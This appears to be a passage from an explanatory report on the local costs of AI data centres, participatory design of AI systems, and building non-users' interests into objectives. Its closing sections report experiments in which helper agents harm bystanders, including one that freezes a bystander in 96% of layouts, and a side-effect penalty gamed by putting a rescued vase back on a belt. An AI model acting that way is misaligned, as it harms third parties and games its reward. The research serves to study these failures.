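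Governments can also shorten the permit process. Tech Policy Press' *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* describes a July 2025 executive order that aims to speed up federal permits for data centres. Two months later, the EPA announced plans to let developers start building the parts of a site that emit nothing, such as the buildings, before they have an air permit. That could save months without any extra pollution if the permit is certain to be granted, but otherwise the permit hearing will take place after the plant is partly built.

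### Who bears the health, water and electricity costs

Much of the evidence on health comes from models. Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024) that air pollution linked to US data centres could cost the public more than $20 billion a year by about 2030. They calculated emissions from forecasts of electricity use, then used an EPA model to convert the pollution into illness, deaths and dollars. The result depends heavily on those forecasts and on how clean the grid becomes. Most of the pollution comes from power plants elsewhere, so unless a data centre has turbines on site, its neighbours may not be the people who breathe it.

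Measurements around xAI's first Memphis data centre are harder to interpret. In 2025 University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, reported that peak nitrogen dioxide levels next to the site had risen by 79%, though peaks can rise a lot while the average hardly changes. The city commissioned its own tests, at three places over two days, and announced that it found no dangerous levels, but the tests did not measure ozone, the area's main air problem. An independent monitor running from a year before the turbines arrived would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

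JLARC, the research agency of Virginia's legislature, found in 2024 that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more. National totals are therefore of little use to a town that relies on one well field. Cooling with air instead of evaporating water reduces a data centre's water use, but it usually takes more electricity.

Data centres can raise electricity bills for people who live nowhere near them. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available. Its independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without data centres and found that they had added $9.3 billion to the cost, which customers across the region share. But Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew tended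 to have smaller price rises, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. The two findings are compatible, because new demand can lower prices while there is spare capacity and raise them once utilities have to build more. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, found that data centres in the state were paying their share of costs at the time, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040.

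### The case for building

A data centre can pay a lot of tax while needing few schools or roads. JLARC found that in five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. A typical data centre employed about 1,500 people at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it was running. The state also gave up $928 million in sales tax in one year to attract the industry. A town should therefore look at the tax the company will pay after exemptions, and treat most of the jobs as temporary.

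Most of the benefits of a data centre go to people elsewhere, including the users of the AI and of the medical or scientific work it supports. Suppose a data centre is worth $200 million a year to people across the country and costs its neighbours $10 million a year. Any town that considers only its own interests will refuse it, and if every town does so, the country forgoes a net $190 million a year. More probably, the data centre will go to the town that most needs the money or is least able to object.

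This is a strong argument against letting every locality refuse for free, but it also shows how to get agreement, since the operator could pay the neighbours $15 million and still leave everyone better off. An operator that claims enormous benefits would also struggle to argue that it can't afford better filters.

Local opposition stops some projects. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by an AI security company, counted $18 billion of US projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. The news and data company Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. It estimated that about 40% of projects that met sustained opposition were cancelled. Most planned projects met no such opposition, so the chance that neighbours will stop any given project is much lower. The counts also rely on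 news reports, so they may include projects that failed for lack of money but whose developers blamed the neighbours, and they miss unpublicised concessions, such as moving a generator away from a school.

### Hearings, agreements, compensation and vetoes

| Method | What neighbours get | Main weakness | One outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A chance to put objections and evidence on record | Officials only have to consider them | Memphis, 2025: most speakers opposed xAI's first turbines; the county permitted 15, with pollution controls |
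| Community benefits agreement | Promises they can enforce as a contract | The people who sign may not speak for the rest | Los Angeles, 2001: the developer of a sports and entertainment district promised local hiring, affordable homes and $1 million for parks, and a coalition of residents' groups dropped its opposition |
| Compensation | Money or services | The pollution stays | Memphis, 2025: the city council voted to spend a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI within five miles of the site |
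| Local veto | The power to refuse | The project may move a short distance | Tucson, 2025: the city council unanimously refused to annex the Project Blue site and supply it with water; the developer continued outside the city limits, with a design that needs much less water |

Tucson's veto saved a good deal of water in a desert, which no hearing had done. But the data centre will still use the region's electricity, and the city gave up some of its influence by leaving the site outside its boundary. Only a body that covers everyone affected could have refused the whole project. Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent comes closest to such a power.

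Residents can negotiate a good benefits agreement only if they have something to trade, usually the ability to delay a permit. Residents of Southaven had no permit hearing before the turbines arrived, so they had nothing to offer xAI in return for quieter machines. A hearing can therefore be valuable even when officials are likely to approve the project. An agreement should set a payment for each broken promise, name who can enforce it, and bind any later owner, because companies often sell data centres.

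Compensation works best for the harm that remains after the company has fitted reasonable controls. Residents may welcome a new park within five miles of a turbine, but a filter on the turbine would do more for a child with asthma. If the people nearest the site would face a serious health risk even with the best controls, officials should refuse the permit, no matter how many other residents want the tax revenue.

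### Questions to answer before construction

The depot's table of affected groups still has a blank row for people who live beside its software supplier's computers. Suppose the supplier says the software uses 10 kilowatts in a 100-megawatt data centre, or one part in 10,000. That share is too small for the depot's managers to bargain with on the neighbours' behalf, and cancelling the contract would barely change the local air quality. The managers can still fill in the row and ask the supplier the questions below before they renew.

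1. Who will own the site, who will use it, and when does any confidentiality agreement end?
2. How much electricity will it need at full size, including later phases, and where will that come from on the first day?
3. What could every turbine and backup generator emit in a year if all of them ran as much as the rules allow?
4. Which permits does the company say it doesn't need, who agreed, and where can residents read the reasons?
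5. If any equipment is temporary, on what date must it leave, and who can extend that date?
6. What do the air, noise and water measurements show now, and who will keep taking them?
7. Who lives, studies or works closest, what are they already exposed to, and which of them live under another local or state government?
8. How much water will the site take on the hottest day of a dry year, and who gets less if there isn't enough?
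9. Who pays for the new power lines if the company leaves after five years?
10. How much tax will it pay after exemptions, and how many permanent jobs will it have to provide?
11. What can the next hearing still change?
12. If the company breaks a condition, who can order it to stop, and how quickly?

If the answer to the eleventh question is "nothing", the officials should postpone the contracts rather than hold the hearing.

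## Giving affected people a part in design and deployment

The parcel depot's managers have told workers that their representatives will help set the idle threshold, and residents that a panel will help decide the van routes. Neither promise commits the managers to much yet. They could keep their promise to the residents with a panel that has no budget or vote and first meets after they have renewed the routing contract.

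Participatory design means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. It began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, when researchers involved workers in planning their own jobs and workplaces. Employees with a works council now have some of that influence by law. Most other people affected by AI have only the influence an organiser chooses to give them.

### Arnstein's ladder

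Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in a programme for poor city neighbourhoods. In 1969 she published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get. On the two lowest of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or cure the participants. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called all three tokenism. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

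The depot's managers inform residents if they send them a map of the routes, and consult them if they hold a meeting about the map but then choose the routes alone. Giving two residents seats on a committee with eight managers would be placation, because the managers could always outvote them. Residents take part in deciding only if the managers can't adopt a route without their agreement. You can usually place a process on the ladder by asking what happens when the participants and the organiser disagree.

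Arnstein admitted that the ladder treats citizens and officials as two uniform groups. But the residents of Mill Lane and of the street that would get its vans are all citizens, and the two groups want opposite things. A higher rung also isn't always better, because if Mill Lane's residents had complete control of the routes, they could send every van past another neighbourhood's school.

### How much power participants have had

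In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most of the projects only consulted people.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input into the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
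| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The figure is zero partly because the researchers set these up as AI projects from the start. But it means that nobody who objected to the system itself could have won. At the depot, a typical project would let pickers redesign the screen that shows a warning but leave the ten minutes unchanged.

Participants also had few chances to change their minds or check what the researchers did with their answers. Researchers asked people for their preferences or values in 68 of the projects, but only once in 57 of those. The interviewees said they had wanted to offer more, but deadlines, performance targets and short grants made them scale back.

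*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 projects, looks much more encouraging. It classes 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation. Most of the difference is probably because Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions. That rule would have excluded many of the projects in the 2023 review. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and warns against treating the collection as a census.

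In both reviews, participants rarely work on the model itself. In Mushkani's collection, they helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in nine. That may not matter much if people have already set the limits that engineers must work within, but it becomes serious when an engineer later turns "less noise" into a number and nobody asks the residents whether it is the right one.

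Non-users are particularly easy to leave out. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects and found that researchers mostly recruited people who would use a system's output or who labelled its data. One project, which built a tool for healthcare workers, left out patients because they were hard to involve and less directly connected to the tool. A depot that followed this pattern would invite its supervisors and van drivers but nobody from Mill Lane.

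### Choosing who takes part

An organiser can accept volunteers, invite delegates from existing groups, or draw names at random. In the 2023 review, project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of 80 projects, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends".

Volunteers are easy to find and tend to care about the subject, but they also tend to be people with free evenings. Delegates from a union or tenants' association can report back to their members and will probably still be there next year. All five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on personal networks, and they found it easier to reach people through organisations that a community already trusted. But one of them warned that recruiting through familiar contacts means hearing from the same people with the same interests. A delegate can't speak for people who never joined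 the organisation.

A lottery avoids hand-picking, but people can still decline. Suppose the depot writes to 600 residents, some on the busiest streets and some on the streets that would get the traffic instead. If 5% accept, the managers can draw a panel of 12 from 30 names. They can balance the panel by street and age, but they still know nothing about the 570 people who didn't reply, some of whom may work nights or not read the language of the letter. Visiting a sample of those people at home would probably improve the panel more than refining the lottery.

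The depot could sensibly use both methods. Its workers can elect delegates, because they share an employer and need people who can deal with the managers every month. The residents have no organisation in common, so a lottery suits them better.

### Timing, pay and expert help

According to *The urban right to AI*, participation tends to feel tokenistic when it begins after an organiser has fixed the objectives and the data, because people can no longer change the basic choices. At the depot, participation would need to begin before the managers renew the routing contract, while they can still ask suppliers for a program that accepts a limit on vans per street.

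Involving people early can also save money. *Participatory AI* (2025), which reviews several Scandinavian projects, describes one called Wikinsert in which participants explicitly rejected automation, so the team avoided building features nobody wanted. But in another of the projects, the researchers chose the AI methods themselves and designed only the interfaces with participants.

People also need to be able to afford to attend. The depot's earlier budget of €1,920 a year pays 12 residents for four meetings, but it doesn't cover childcare, an interpreter or the time a tenants' association spends finding people. Interviewees in *RelAItionship Building* stressed that partner organisations need money for such work too. Like a works council, the panel also needs its own expert, which the budget doesn't cover. Ten hours with a traffic engineer of its choice, at €100 an hour, would add €1,000.

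### When participation mainly serves the organiser

"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning", by Mona Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much of AI depends on participation as work. Somebody who picks out traffic lights to prove they are human may be helping to train a vision system, without pay and often without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues use "participation-washing" to mean treating such work, or a single workshop, as if it gave people power.

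*Power to the People?*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, also warns that organisers can use participation to extract knowledge from a community or to make a decision look legitimate. One of its examples shows how to avoid this. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases so that it could build speech recognition for their language. It collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It kept control of the recordings and licensed their use for the benefit of Māori, so the contributors' work did not become a free dataset for a technology company.

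An organiser can also use the sessions to change participants' opinions. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review that found several AI projects had tried to "fix" people's opinions instead of engaging with them. Arnstein would have put those projects near the bottom of the ladder. The depot's managers would be doing the same if they judged the panel a success because residents complained less about the vans afterwards.

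These criticisms don't show that organisers are usually cynical. An engineer may sincerely want advice but have no authority to act on it. Either way, the participants have wasted their time, so the organiser should find out who has the authority to act on the advice before inviting anyone.

### A food charity's allocation program

The most detailed example of people shaping an algorithm comes from 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Volunteers drive the food to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often made the convenient choice, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. A fairer distribution might mean longer drives for volunteers.

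For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 donors, volunteers, charity staff and staff of recipient organisations settle that trade-off. The method had four steps.

1. **Choosing between pairs.** Each person saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The pairs differed in travel time, local poverty, how recently each recipient had been given food, and five other factors. A program then estimated how much weight that person gave to each factor.
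2. **Writing rules.** Those who wanted to could also assign points to the factors directly. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter.
3. **Picking a model.** Participants compared the model that the program had learned with the one they had written. Of the 15 who got this far, ten preferred the learned model. One man kept his own rules although the learned model matched 90% of his answers and his rules only 76%, because he thought policy should follow from principles.
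4. **Voting.** For each new donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings.

The voting method is called the Borda rule. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A gets two points, B three and C one. B wins because both models rank it first or second.

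Some votes counted for more than others, and nearly all the participants thought they should. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the voting power. The program shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked recipients, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

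When Lee and colleagues tested the finished program on the charity's past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants said they trusted the program and thought it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the dispatchers made decisions.

These are good results, but they don't show that participation caused the improvement. The researchers compared the program with busy dispatchers, who often chose what was convenient. A programmer working alone could also have made the program favour poorer neighbourhoods, and might have achieved the same gain in a week. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed a second program, designed by experts without the participants. The participants' favourable opinions are also weak evidence, because eight of the 23 left after the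 early sessions when their schedules or jobs changed.

The people who eat the food are the non-users here and have more at stake than any donor, but they took no part. The researchers explain that staff of the recipient organisations spoke for these clients because they usually don't know how the food reaches them and the charity had no contact details for them. That is understandable in a first trial, but it left the clients without votes of their own.

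### Amsterdam's welfare clients

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to score welfare applications and flag those to investigate for possible fraud or error. The city took unusual care, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Its staff chose a type of model they could explain, left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, and tested the results for bias.

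They also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and advocates. The council opposed it. Its members doubted that the model would be fair and also objected to the city using an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help. The city went ahead with a pilot.

An early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities more often than others, and men more often than women. The developers adjusted the weight of the cases in the training data, which reduced the difference. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias came back in the opposite direction, with more Dutch nationals and more women wrongly flagged. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project late that year, after spending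 an estimated €500,000.

The clients who objected to Smart Check were right, but the project stopped because of the pilot's results, not their objection. If the model had been accurate and unbiased, the city could have adopted it against the wishes of the clients' own council, which had only the power to advise. Some members didn't want applicants scored at all, and better test results would not have resolved that objection.

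The city's position has some merit. It answers to all its voters, including those who want it to check for fraud, and an advisory body of 15 shouldn't necessarily have a veto over welfare policy. Ending the project also left the decisions with caseworkers, who may be biased too. But the city could have asked its elected council to vote on the clients' objection before building the model. Instead it went ahead and used the pilot to answer a narrower question.

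### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency that the city, provincial and federal governments had set up together, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a 12-acre district named Quayside. Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, proposed streets with sensors that would adjust traffic signals and track how people used public space.

The company held public meetings and workshops, set up a panel of 36 residents chosen by lottery, and said it had heard from more than 21,000 people. Its 2019 plan was more than 1,500 pages long.

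Nobody had settled who would make the main decisions, particularly about data. Sidewalk Labs, which wanted to install the sensors, also drafted the rules for them and proposed a new body, an "Urban Data Trust", to approve data collection in the district. A resident who disliked the rules could complain to Sidewalk Labs, Waterfront Toronto or any of three governments, and each could say that another was responsible. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned in 2018 when she learned that other firms in the district might not have to remove people's identities from the data they collected. The plan had also grown from the 12 acres in the competition to 190.

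Opponents organised their own campaign, and in October 2019 Waterfront Toronto made Sidewalk Labs return to the original 12 acres and drop the data trust. The public agency could do this because it controlled whether the project went ahead. The 36 residents never had that power, and the project's 21,000 conversations were no substitute for deciding early who could reject a proposal. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic, so no one can tell from this project whether a better consultation would have produced a district that Toronto wanted.

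### Evidence from environmental decisions

Studies of participation in AI cover only single cases, so broader evidence has to come from other fields. Jens Newig and colleagues collected 305 published case studies of public environmental decisions in Western democracies, such as river plans, factory permits and waste sites. Some decisions involved a lot of participation and some almost none, so the researchers could compare them.

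Three people independently read the material on each case and rated how widely the process represented different groups, how intensively participants communicated, and how much power participants had over the decision. They then scored the decision from -4 to 4, according to how much better or worse it would make the environment than carrying on as before. For example, a plan to restore a short stretch of the River Brent in London scored 2.6 because it was a clear improvement but left much of the river in a concrete channel.

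An early analysis by the same group found that the power given to participants was the most stable predictor of a decision that protected the environment. More intensive communication predicted stronger protection for nature, but not for people's health. Both analyses accounted for whether the government agency already wanted a good environmental result, because such an agency might also be more willing to share power.

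*Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025) later analysed 269 of the cases and separated long-lasting problems from ones that could be solved sooner. The table shows how much higher the decision scored when each feature was one standard deviation above average, roughly the difference between a typical case and one in the top sixth. An asterisk marks results unlikely to be due to chance.

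| Feature of the process | All cases | Short-term problems | Long-term problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation (reasoned discussion) | 0.31* | 0.20* | 0.53* |
| Power given to participants | 0.18* | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Conservation interests represented | 0.19* | 0.28* | 0.06 |
| Economic development interests represented | -0.18* | -0.24* | -0.10 |
| The agency's own environmental aims | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.30* |

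In a second version of the analysis, Rose and colleagues found that having ordinary citizens represented made practically no difference. Citizens' presence seems to matter less than what they can do in the process. Skilled facilitation had no clear effect either, which is a reason for organisers to be cautious about spending the whole budget on it.

The effects are modest on a scale with a range of eight points, and they are correlations. Nobody assigned participation at random, and a town with well-organised residents may get both more power and better decisions. The scores also rate what officials decided, so a good plan would score well even if nobody carried it out. The cases came from published studies, and researchers may prefer to write about striking ones. *Case study meta-analysis in the social sciences* (2022) checked for distortions due to publication type, the people scoring and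 the variables, and found some, but they were small or arose only in complex conditions.

The depot's managers can take some guidance from this. Traffic noise is a short-term problem, since they could change the routes overnight, and for such problems it mattered most whose interests were represented. It is also partly a health problem, for which more talking didn't predict better decisions. Both findings suggest that the managers should worry less about the quality of the discussion and more about whether residents of the busiest streets are on the panel and have a vote. But the findings come from public decisions, such as river plans, that took almost four years on average, so they may not apply to routing software.

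### What kind of success the evidence supports

Organisers often say that participation "worked", which can mean at least four things: participants were satisfied, the design changed, the results improved, or the decision became more legitimate.

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure but, as with appeals, the least informative. Changes to a design are better evidence, and an outsider can check them, but the changed system may never be used. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that non-profit partners had stopped using the algorithms they had built together, in some cases because the partner had changed how it collected data.

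Better results are much harder to establish, because AI projects almost never have a comparison group. A company with ten depots could create one by drawing lots to decide which five set up panels this year and which five wait until next year. It could then compare the number of vans on the worst streets and the share of warnings that were wrong. Ten depots are too few to reveal a small effect, but the comparison would still be stronger evidence than most AI projects have produced.

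No experiment can settle whether a decision is legitimate. But an organiser who argues that people had a right to a say, whatever the results, has to show that people really had one, so who held the power becomes more important.

### Signs of a sham and a record to check

Some warning signs of token participation appear before the first meeting. The organiser may have already signed the contract, or be unable to name a decision that participants could change. It may ask for "input" without saying when it will reply. Later, it may publish attendance figures and photographs but no list of proposals, or count a resident's presence as agreement. Sometimes the organiser accepts only changes it had already planned.

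The managers may have a good reason to reject a proposal, such as a weak bridge on the alternative route, so a refusal isn't itself a sign of bad faith. If they accept every proposal, the panel might have discussed only trivial matters.

Mushkani proposes that any record of participation state at least the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which draws on four urban AI projects, suggests a ledger that also covers recruitment, roles, consent, pay and the changes participants brought about. An auditor should also ask who could have stopped the system. The depot's record for its first year might look like this.

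| Entry | What the depot recorded | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The panel first met in March; the managers renewed the routing contract in June | Compare the minutes with the date on the contract |
| Recruitment | 600 invited, 30 accepted, 12 drawn by lot; two left | Ask to see the draw, and ask the two why they left |
| Consent | Members agreed to minutes without their names | Read the form and the published minutes |
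| Pay and advice | €20 an hour; €1,000 for an engineer whom the panel chose | Look at the payments and ask the engineer who gave the instructions |
| Questions | Open: routes and start times. Closed: the number of vans | Check that residents knew this before they joined |
| Proposals | Nine: four adopted, two adopted with changes, three refused with reasons | Compare the program's settings before and after |
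| Power to stop | The panel can veto a route; only the directors can stop using the program | Read the rule, and look for a case in which the managers lost |

The last two rows are the hardest to fake. An auditor with time for only one check should pick an adopted proposal and look for its effect in practice, not just in the records. If the managers recorded that vans now leave later on school days, the auditor can stand on Mill Lane at 7:10 on a school morning and count the vans.

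## Building non-users' interests into an AI system's objective

The residents' panel meets four times a year. The depot's routing program plans a round for each of 60 vans every working day, or about 15,000 rounds a year, so the panel can discuss very few of them. If its members want the other rounds to be quieter too, someone has to change the program's objective. At present the program minimises only driving time, which gives noise on Mill Lane a weight of zero, even if nobody chose that weight.

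### A weight, a cap, a price or a veto

Suppose the program has two possible routes for one van's morning round. Route A takes 100 minutes and causes 40 units of street disturbance, where a unit is one van passing ten homes. Route B takes 110 minutes and causes 10 units. The managers could have the program minimise this instead of driving time:

cost = minutes + w × disturbance

The weight w is the number of extra minutes of driving the depot will accept to avoid one unit of disturbance. The program picks the route with the lower total. Route A's total is 100 + 40w and Route B's is 110 + 10w, so it picks B when w is more than one third. If the managers set w at 0.1, the totals are 104 for A and 111 for B. The managers could then truthfully announce that the program takes account of residents, even though this van would stay on Route A.

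The managers could instead set a cap that forbids any route with more than 20 units, whatever the time saved. They could also charge the depot for each unit and pay the money to residents, or let the panel veto Route A. All four methods can lead to Route B here, but they lead to different choices when the routes change. The table assumes that a driver and van cost €0.60 a minute.

| Method | Original routes | B takes 200 minutes | A causes 20 units and B takes 101 minutes |
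|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.5 | B | A | B |
| Cap of 20 units | B | B | A |
| Price of €0.25 a unit | B | A | B |
| Veto over Route A | B, if residents use it | B, if residents use it | B, if residents use it |

If the program weights noise against savings, a large enough saving for the depot can justify any amount of noise. A cap prevents that, but the program then gives no weight to noise below the limit. In the last column, it sends the van past twice as many homes to save one minute. A cap on each round would also let all 60 vans use the same street, for a total of 1,200 units, so the managers should cap each street's daily total instead. They also need a rule for days when roadworks make the cap impossible to meet.

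Unlike a weight, a price gives residents some money for the disturbance that remains. But its effect depends on wages. If the cost of a driver and van rises to €0.80 a minute, Route A costs €90 and Route B €90.50, and the van goes back to Route A although nobody has changed the price. The effect of a weight measured in minutes doesn't depend on wages.

Residents can use a veto for reasons that no formula includes, such as a school crossing that has lost its warden. But a veto is too slow for daily planning, and the people on Route B may want one too. The depot could sensibly combine three of the methods: a cap on each street's daily total, a weight to reduce disturbance below the cap, and a veto for routes that residents still find unacceptable.

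### Who sets the weight

A higher w would mean more driving time for the managers, and a lower one would mean more noise for the residents, so neither group should set it alone. Residents could help set it by answering questions such as "Should a van drive ten minutes longer to avoid 30 units of disturbance?" Anyone who says yes has a w of at least one third. The food charity in Pittsburgh learned its participants' weights from choices like these.

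Someone also has to decide what counts as disturbance, and that decision can matter as much as w. Suppose all of Route B's passes come before 7 am, and the panel thinks early passes should count triple. Route B now causes 30 units instead of 10, and it is chosen only if w is more than 1. A manager who accepted the panel's weight but kept control of the definition of disturbance could still get almost any route.

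If the panel and the managers can't agree, the local council could set a minimum weight or a cap for all delivery companies. That would also protect the depot from a competitor that saves money by ignoring residents.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Disturbance is fairly easy to count, but it is harder to measure what someone loses when another person's assistant keeps getting in their way. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that reserves all the good meeting rooms, propose measuring this loss using empowerment, which is how much a person's own actions influence what happens next.

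Technically, it is the mutual information between someone's actions over the next few steps and the state they end up in, or how much you learn about the result from knowing what the person did. Suppose there are four free rooms and a colleague tries one at random. If you know which room the colleague tries, you know which one they get, which is two bits of information. If the assistant has already reserved two of the rooms, two of the four choices leave the colleague with no room, and the figure falls to 1.5 bits. If it has reserved all four, the colleague's choice makes no difference and the figure is zero.

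Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, counting later steps slightly less, and compare two assistants:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the baseline, and a different baseline can change the result. If a dispatch program sends 80 vans a day past a house on Mill Lane, it is responsible for 50 of them compared with a human dispatcher who would have sent 30, but for all 80 compared with having no depot.

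The theorem concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a unit, for a total loss of at least five units. If the bystander gains at most three units from everything else the assistant does differently, the bystander ends up at least two units worse off. In general, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever the losses from the extra harmful actions exceed the largest possible gains from its other differences in behavior.

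This is close to an accounting exercise, and it doesn't show how often real assistants take such actions. It does show that a deployer needs to find out, because an assistant in almost any shared space will have chances to help one person in ways that leave another worse off.

### What happened in the gridworlds

To find out how often this happens in a simple setting, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random gridworlds, which are simulated rooms of five squares by five. Each contains a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander walk towards their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user.

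They tried two versions of that objective. In one, the assistant maximised the user's empowerment. In the other, it worked out the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They also varied what the assistant could do.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: user's empowerment as objective | Bystander disempowered: user's goal as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
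| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The percentages are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence compared with an assistant that acted at random. They do not measure how much influence was lost. The lower figures are less alarming than they may look, because at 43% the bystander did at least as well in most layouts.

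The bottom row shows a much more striking difference between assistants that had the same rooms and powers but different objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise, which it removed by freezing the bystander. The other assistant estimated the user's future options by assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. Neither objective mentioned the bystander. With the weaker assistants in the top two rows, the choice of objective made no statistically significant difference.

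The assistant could also do harm by failing to act. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but the user's goal never appeared there, so it had no reason to. A routing program could fail residents in the same way if it never tried a quieter route that took exactly as long.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

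One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. When they trained it on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest.

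As a result, the user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more. This is the same choice as the depot's, because the sum gives the bystander a weight of one, and a different weight would produce a different compromise. The researchers acknowledge that the mathematics does not determine whom to prioritise. But in one layout they show in detail, the user still did better with the joint objective than with an assistant that acted at random. A user who complains about reaching fewer goals may therefore be comparing the joint objective with an assistant that ignored everyone else.

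The experiments are much simpler than a workplace. The boards have 25 squares, and the measure covers only the next three steps. The bystander follows a fixed method of finding a path, while a real colleague might learn to book rooms earlier or complain to the manager. With several bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them could do. The estimate of empowerment is also rough. After the person's first move, everyone in the calculation moves at random, including the assistant, so the estimate reflects the position the assistant has put someone in better than it reflects what the assistant would do next.

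Empowerment also leaves out a lot of what people care about. The measure could register that a child can no longer cross Mill Lane safely, but it would largely miss the harm to a resident whom the vans wake at six, who loses sleep but has as many options as before. It also treats all influence as good, including a burglar's influence over a door. A deployer could use it to spot people who have lost control of their surroundings, but would still need to measure noise, injuries and pay separately.

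### Penalties for side effects

Researchers were working on a related problem before anyone applied empowerment to bystanders. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that carries a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Nobody can list everything that matters, so researchers looked for a general penalty on unnecessary change.

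One such penalty, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues call relative reachability, grows when the robot makes situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. The robot is penalized for breaking a vase because no action can restore it. Another penalty, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, grows when the robot's own ability to pursue a range of other goals changes. Neither penalty requires anyone to describe the vase in the robot's objective.

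A penalty for side effects can fail when it compares the world with what would have happened had the AI system done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under this penalty, the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken anyway.

Neither penalty includes other people's choices, and Yang and colleagues object that this can hide a loss. If a colleague can get a meeting room only when the manager's assistant happens to release one, the room is still reachable, but the colleague no longer has much influence over whether they get it.

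*Be Considerate* (2022), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, includes other people's interests directly in an agent's objective. The agent is rewarded for the future rewards that others can expect after it acts, or for the tasks they will still be able to carry out. Since their goals are usually unknown, it averages over several possible goals, weighted by how likely each one is. A separate coefficient sets how much other people's interests count relative to the agent's own task. In one version, which resembles a duty not to harm, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. The full version also rewards leaving them better off, which makes it closer to a duty to help.

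These experiments also used simple simulated worlds. The main lesson for the depot is that its program should count effects that remain after a van finishes its round. For example, a parked van that blocks a wheelchair ramp all afternoon affects people who need the ramp but adds nothing to the driving time.
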